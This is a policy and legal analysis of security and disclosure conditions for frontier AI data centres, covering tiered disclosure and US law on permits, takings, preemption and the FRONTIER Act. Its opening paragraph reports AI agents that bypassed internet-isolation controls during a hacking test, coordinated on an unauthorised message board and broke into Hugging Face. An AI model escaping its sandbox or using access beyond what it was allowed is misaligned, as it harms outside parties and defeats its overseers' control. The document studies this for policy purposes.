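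In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and the company is now restricting internet access further. Security conditions are mostly meant to keep attackers out and stop model weights from leaving the site. A cap on outgoing data sized to stop the theft of a terabyte model might not have prevented this break-in, because hacking another company's servers can take very little data. Conditions should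 therefore probably also limit which outside systems a site's AI agents can reach. The investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it provides little evidence about which limits would have worked. The SL5 draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to a later version.

### What disclosure could give an attacker

- **Public plans** would help a saboteur most if they showed parts that take months to replace. Plans of the secure zones would also save a thief some of the work of getting in.
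- **Supplier names** could tell a foreign intelligence service which companies to infiltrate. RAND's list of attack routes includes both tampered equipment and vendors who hold information about their customers.
- **Inspector access** creates more people to bribe, blackmail or impersonate. An inspector might also learn things by accident. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some research secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.
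- **Personal names** in public files can put people at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre.

These risks vary a lot within each category. For example, Harris and Harris write that one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's supply of a management chip found on server boards. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a disclosure that this company supplies a site, but much more from the name of the small local firm that maintains the door locks.

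RAND's SL4 measures include keeping sensitive details of the security system secret, and nuclear regulators also withhold the details of security plans, but neither precedent requires hiding a site's water use.

### What secrecy costs

Neighbours need figures to check a developer's promises. They also need to know what fuel and chemicals a site stores, in case an accident or attack damages it. Emergency services can hold the full inventory, but residents need at least evacuation advice.

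When operators don't report break-ins, regulators can't learn from them, and nobody can warn other operators about the same kind of attack. The American Security Project finds that operators rarely tell the authorities or the public about physical intrusions at data centres, because they don't have to. IAPS gives the example of a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company did not report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. That judgement may have been correct, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to make it.

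Secrecy can also leave technical weaknesses in place. IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study how much information AI chips leak through their emissions because the designs are not public. A well-funded state can buy the chips and study them anyway.

### Tiered disclosure for a 500 MW site

The table below applies tiered disclosure to the hypothetical 500 MW site, assuming a landlord owns it and one AI developer rents all of it. The site has about 625,000 H100-equivalents and a peak demand of 700 MW.

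| Information | Public | Regulator | Cleared inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 MW of IT load, 700 MW peak demand | Load of each building, planned expansions | Meter readings for each hall |
| Local effects | Monthly energy and water use, noise, emissions | The records behind those figures | Only if a figure looks wrong |
| Companies | Real owner and main tenant | Investors above 5%, customers using a large share of the computing | Contracts and customer records |
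| Chips | A broad range, such as 500,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents | 250,000 GB200s, updated after each replacement | Serial numbers and rack map |
| AI training | Whether the site trains frontier models | Size and timing of planned runs | Usage logs |
| Suppliers | Main building contractor | Country of origin of critical parts | Full list of parts and makers |
| Drawings | Outline, height, roads, distance from homes | Floor plan without security features | Complete drawings |
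| Security | Standard met, name of assessor, date | Summary of weaknesses and deadlines for fixing them | Full plan and results of test attacks |
| Break-ins | Yearly total, published after repairs | First report within 24 hours | Logs and physical evidence |
| Weights and training code | Nothing | Nothing | No copies |

The inspectors would read the material in the right-hand column at the site and take away only their findings. If they took copies, the inspectorate's computers would hold the security plans of every frontier site in the country, and one successful hack would expose them all. The regulator's files are also an attractive target, which is a reason to keep them short.

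Inspectors can count chips and test doors with the researchers' screens switched off, but it is harder to check what the chips are computing without exposing confidential information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof processor to each AI chip. The processor could, for example, confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing how much computing it used. Developers would still have to build these devices and convince everyone that nobody could tamper with them. Until then, the measures in the table rely heavily on inspectors to keep what they see confidential.

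### Security or commercial preference

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. A developer that hides its name may get cheaper land, and one that hides its water use may face less opposition. These reasons explain some of their behaviour better than fear of attack does. Companies give journalists tours and announce power capacity and chip orders to impress investors. Yet almost none of the projects in the Texas audit had agreed to publish even their water use and noise, although noise readings seem unlikely to help anyone steal a model.

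The opposing argument is that facts that are harmless on their own can help attackers when combined. A site's size, tenant and opening date together suggest which building will hold the next frontier model, and when. Even a single figure can reveal too much if the operator publishes it too often. Second-by-second power data could show when a training run starts and stops, and the SL5 draft requires filtered power partly because attackers can learn from signals carried on a power line. A monthly total reveals far less and still gives neighbours the information they need.

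How much disclosure helps also depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service can see a site's size and location by satellite, and may have an employee on the inside. Even at SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that an attacker may have spent longer studying the system than its builders did. A small group planning sabotage has fewer resources, and a detailed equipment layout could save it a lot of work. Harris and Harris found that a cheap attack could do enormous damage, which is a good reason to keep those layouts out of county files, but not to withhold annual or monthly totals.

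An authority could make the operator justify each item it wants to withhold by explaining which kind of attacker the information would help, and why that attacker could not get it from a satellite image, a public road or the company's own press releases. The operator could easily justify withholding guard schedules, but not water use. The tenant's name is harder to judge, because it helps a spy choose a target and helps a rival guess the developer's plans. But thousands of construction workers and suppliers are likely to find out who the tenant is, so a spy probably will too, possibly before residents do.

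## Whether US law lets an authority attach security conditions

A federal agency that leases out land can demand almost any security standard, while a county that issues a building permit probably cannot require a company to protect its model from foreign spies. Other American authorities have powers between these two. No court appears to have ruled on a condition about model weights, so the right-hand column below is inferred from cases on other subjects, such as beach houses, pesticides and raisins.

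| Authority | Settled law | Inference for security conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency as landlord | Congress has very wide power over federal land, and agencies set terms within the leasing laws | Strong, including for model weights |
| Federal agency as funder | Congress can attach clear conditions that relate to the programme | Strong if Congress has authorised them |
| Federal agency doing an environmental review | The review dictates a procedure, not a result | Very weak |
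| Congress | It can regulate activity that substantially affects interstate commerce | Strong, on private land too |
| State legislature | It has general power over health, safety and welfare | Uncertain, mainly because of federal preemption |
| City or county | It has only the powers its state gives it, and must justify demands for property or money | Strong for water and noise, weak for model weights |

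### The federal government as landlord and funder

The Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for federal property. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), the Supreme Court repeated its earlier view that this power is "without limitations". An agency has only the part of this power that Congress has delegated to it. The law on military leases allows terms that the Secretary thinks will promote national defence or the public interest, and the Energy Department has a similar law for some of its land. A duty to protect a frontier model from a foreign state easily fits that wording. The wording is probably also why Biden's lease terms of January 2025 applied only where the Secretaries agreed that the terms served those aims.

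An agency's authority is less certain for lease terms that still apply when model weights are moved to another site. A tenant that signs such a lease has agreed to those terms, but the agency's legal position would be stronger if it could explain how a badly protected copy elsewhere harms the programme on its own land.

Congress could also make data centres on federal land follow local rules. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* notes that federal facilities are generally immune from state permits, but that Congress can waive this immunity, as it did in the Clean Air Act. Even without a waiver, a private tenant may have less immunity than the government. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's requirement that a private mining company get a state permit for work in a national forest.

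Funding conditions have more limits. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about highway money and the drinking age, conditions on grants to states must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. For private recipients, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government can define what its money pays for but cannot use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. A government lender could therefore require the data centre it finances to be secure, but could not require the developer to publicly endorse the government's views on AI.

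The condition also has to be enforceable. The AI Now Institute says that many conditions in the CHIPS Act were not legally binding and that officials dropped them in practice. One exception was the Commerce Department's power to take back up to the full subsidy. The institute wants automatic repayment for any breach, based on independent data rather than the company's own claims. That would work well for a security condition if an outside assessor had tested the site.

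### Environmental review cannot do the job

NEPA requires environmental reviews but does not bind an agency to any particular decision. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Opponents wanted the agency to study the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, but the Court held that it did not have to study those separate projects. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on such questions and called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

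An agency could therefore publish a long study of a data centre's vulnerability to sabotage and then approve it without requiring any extra security. NEPA might not even require the study. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether nuclear regulators must consider terrorist attacks under NEPA, and after *Seven County* a court seems less likely to require it. Theft of model weights is further from NEPA's subject, because copying a file does not affect the physical environment.

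A security condition needs a basis in some other law, and the usual permits don't provide one. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations require conditions on wetlands permits to relate directly to the impacts of the proposal. The Corps could make a developer replace a marsh, but it would struggle to justify a limit on outgoing data under that rule.

### A licence from Congress

Congress could fill the gap with a federal licence for frontier AI data centres, for which nuclear licences are a long-standing precedent. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate economic activity that substantially affects trade between states, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court applied this even to cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use. A gigawatt site full of imported chips falls much more clearly within that power. The power would almost certainly also cover a company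 that trained models only for itself, so Congress would not have to copy Singapore's exemption for in-house sites.

The president could not create such a licence alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance. A court would probably reject a security licence based on the Clean Air Act. Even modest data collection may need a new law. The Congressional Research Service lists a Senate bill, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, that would authorise the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect electricity data specifically from data centres.

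### The test for state and city permits

State and local governments can restrict how people use land, but the Fifth Amendment forbids them from taking private property without paying for it. A government could try to avoid paying by requiring an owner to give up property in exchange for a permit, and an owner who badly wants to build may agree. The Supreme Court has developed a two-part test to prevent this.

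The first part comes from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A couple wanted to replace a bungalow with a larger beach house, and the commission demanded that they let the public walk across their beach. Its stated concern was that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. A path along the sand would not restore that view, so the demand lacked an "essential nexus", or connection, to the harm.

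*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added the second part of the test. A shop owner wanted to expand a store, and the city demanded land for flood control and a cycle path. Floods and traffic were real concerns, but the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between its demand and the effects of the expansion.

The Court extended the test to demands for money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Justia's summary of *Koontz* explains that the test applied even though the district might have been able to refuse the permit outright. So even an authority that can refuse a data centre is limited in what it can demand in return for approving one.

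The most recent case is *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), in which a man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The justices held unanimously that the test covers conditions set by a legislature as well as those an official sets for one applicant. The Court left open whether a condition on a whole class of properties must be tailored as closely as a condition on a single property. That question matters for AI data centres because a state would presumably write one rule for every site above a certain size, such as 100 MW.

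An ordinary restriction on use faces a more lenient standard than the two-part test, and is usually valid unless it destroys too much of the property's value or upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations. According to Howe's *Court rules for property owner in building fee dispute*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's view was that the two-part test applies only if the demand would be a taking outside the permit process.

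### Water reports and model weights

Suppose a county attaches two conditions to a permit. The developer must report its water use every month and protect the model weights on the site against foreign states.

| Question | Water reports | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the condition take property or money? | Probably not | Probably not for shielding or access rules; perhaps for a fee to fund inspectors |
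| Is it connected to a local effect of the project? | Yes, the site draws on the local supply | Barely, since the main harm is national |
| Is it proportionate to that effect? | Yes, a meter reading costs very little | Hard to show without a local effect to measure |

The water condition would survive a legal challenge on any reading of the law. The weights condition would probably fail the two-part test, but a court might never apply that test, because a rule about walls and doors looks more like a fire code than a demand that the owner give up land.

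The county still needs authority under state law, which normally lets it zone for local health, safety and welfare. Foreign espionage has little to do with those purposes, but sabotage is much more relevant because a fire in stored diesel or batteries would endanger the people next door. A county could therefore reasonably require fences, guards and an emergency plan, and some of those measures would also slow down a thief. It would have little basis for limiting how fast data leaves the building.

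A state legislature has a better argument, because someone with a stolen model could use it to attack the state's own hospitals, and states have always made laws against theft. But foreign policy belongs to the federal government. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with Congress's own sanctions. A condition that names particular countries, or excludes their investors, is open to the same challenge. The state would do better to require the same protection against every attacker, without mentioning foreign governments.

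States and cities may have more freedom to attach security conditions when they offer something of their own, such as public land or a tax break. The developer can decline the offer and still build, so the condition looks less coercive.

### Federal preemption in late 2026

Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But the order is not a statute, and *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, expected the administration's legal theories to face significant obstacles in court.

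Almost a year later, no court had reached a final ruling on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict, but that theory has little to do with data centre buildings.

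Trump's order calls on White House advisers to draft a law that overrides state AI rules but spares otherwise lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. This gives the California and Texas disclosure measures some protection, but the exception covers only the proposed law. It does not stop the task force from suing over a data-centre rule, and the Center for American Progress argues in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt such rules.

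Congress could settle the matter. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate the developers of the most powerful models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral to committee on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas:

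- transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI
- third-party auditing and independent verification
- incident reporting

Generally applicable laws would still apply, so a state could collect water-use figures. It could probably also make a landlord install shielding, since a landlord is not an AI developer. Making the tenant publish its security standard and hire an outside assessor would closely resemble the transparency and auditing requirements reserved for Congress. A requirement only to meet SL4 falls between these cases, and lawyers could dispute whether a state may impose it.

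The bill's terms may change before a vote. In November Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that are more protective than federal ones. This version has better prospects in the Democratic House that sits from January, but the current bill will lapse before then unless Congress passes it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would instead override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) describes a Republican bill to protect towns from developers who sue after losing a zoning vote.

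Federal and state governments might divide authority over AI data centres as they do over nuclear power. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but it let California halt new ones for economic reasons. If Congress created a federal security regime for AI sites, states could probably still regulate water, noise and power bills, but not the security of model weights.

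### Trade secrets as the price of approval

Disclosure raises a separate problem, because the law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let regulators use and publish the test data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it during the several years when the law guaranteed confidentiality. Publishing data submitted after Congress changed the law was not a taking, because companies that applied then knew their data might be disclosed and had accepted this in return for permission to sell.

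The Court has since limited this power to demand secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and argued that this was a condition of selling the rest. The Court rejected the argument because selling raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous chemicals, is not a special benefit from the government.

*Monsanto* applies more readily if a developer is seeking a government benefit, like the pesticide registration in that case, than if it is doing something the Court does not treat as a benefit, like selling raisins in *Horne*. A developer that asks for federal land or a federal loan is clearly seeking a benefit, so *Monsanto* should apply. The argument is much weaker for a building permit on private land, because the Court said in *Nollan* that the right to build on one's own property is not a government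 benefit, even though the owner needs a permit. A federal licence to train frontier models is probably closer to the pesticide registration, especially if Congress explained the danger in the statute.

Who can see the information matters as much as the kind of approval, because publication destroys a secret and a confidential filing does not. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies give the state their ingredient lists, because the state could then publish them. The tiered disclosure set out for the 500 MW site therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one. The regulator should promise confidentiality only for items it intends to keep secret, because under *Monsanto* the promise itself can create the right to compensation.

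### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits duties to publish information because they compel speech. The most lenient rule, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a government require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

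A duty to report megawatts, litres of water and numbers of chips should survive a First Amendment challenge, because these are facts. A duty to report opinions is riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, because the reports would reveal the companies' views on controversial subjects. By analogy, a state might safely ask whether a site trains frontier models, but it might face a serious challenge if it made the developer publish its opinion of how dangerous those models are. This argument already has federal backing, since Trump's order told the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws that compel disclosure in breach of the First Amendment.

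### Inspection without a warrant

Companies have rights against unreasonable searches of their premises. An inspector normally needs a warrant to enter without the company's consent, although an administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because it doesn't require evidence of a crime.

The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard's records and cars without a warrant. The Court allowed it because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections were necessary, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could search. The Court read the exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and the Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral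 decision-maker. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

Data centres are not on the list of closely regulated industries, and a new licensing law would not automatically add them. The Court stressed in *Patel* that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could argue that frontier training does, but a regulator should not design an inspection programme that depends on winning that argument. The regulator could instead write consent to inspections into a lease or licence, and get a warrant when an operator refuses. Judges can issue these warrants without telling the operator in advance, so surprise inspections would still be possible.

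Requiring an owner to grant a right of entry can also count as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California took property when it required farms to admit union organisers. But the Court said that requiring access for reasonable health and safety inspections, as a condition of a permit or licence, should easily pass the connection and proportionality test. A condition that lets inspectors check a data centre's fuel tanks should therefore pass, but a county that wanted them to read a tenant's training logs would have to explain the connection.

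### When the permit holder is a landlord

The company that signs the permit may not develop or run any AI models. At the hypothetical 500 MW site, the landlord holds the approvals and an AI developer owns the servers. Zoning adds to the difficulty because it generally regulates the use of land and not the identity of the user, as New York's highest court held in 1975. A county can therefore restrict the activities in a building more easily than it can restrict who carries them out.

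Lease terms could close much of the gap:

1. The authority lets the landlord rent space for frontier training only under a lease that contains a set of security terms.
2. In the lease, the tenant agrees to meet the standard, report its chips and admit inspectors to its own halls.
3. The tenant puts the same terms into its contract with any customer that uses a large share of the computing.
4. Each contract gives the authority the right to enforce those terms itself.

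The last step is probably the most important, because a landlord with one such tenant would not evict it over a late inventory. At Epoch AI's rates, the tenant would have about $13 billion of servers in a building that cost the landlord about $6 billion. Contract law generally lets two parties give a third the right to enforce their agreement, so the law on this part is fairly settled. Any answer on whether a county could demand such a clause is an inference, and the connection test would again be an obstacle. A federal landlord or a licensing body created by Congress could demand one with much less risk.

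A developer cannot rewrite a lease that a tenant has already signed. But an authority that acts before the developer has found a tenant can have the terms ready before rent negotiations start.

### Regulating the AI developer directly

The other solution is to put the duty on whoever trains the model instead of on the data centre. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act that did this, with independent verification, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a three-year limit on state rules.

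The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Large developers, defined as those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect their weights, hire an outside auditor every year, and register before developing or running a frontier model. Any frontier developer would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but the Commerce Department would get the full text. Auditors may have to read sensitive material on the premises and leave without notes.

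This applies to the weights wherever they are, including in a rented hall, which largely removes the landlord problem. The constitutional basis is also simple, because Congress would be regulating a business that operates across state lines and would not need to connect model theft to a county's roads.

The bill is much weaker on the sites themselves. The registration form asks for the developer's offices and owners, but not its data centres or chips. The bill sets no particular security level, although Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The fine for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is tiny for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. (The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.)

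Like the EU's AI Act, the bill would apply too late to affect a data centre's design, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts training a model above the threshold. If Congress wanted officials to check the building plans, it would need to create a site licence as well.

The two approaches could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. According to Trahan's summary, this would be the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on those grounds. Read literally, that limit might stop the Energy Department from using a lease to halt a dangerous training run on its own land. If Congress wanted both powers, it would have to say so in the bill.
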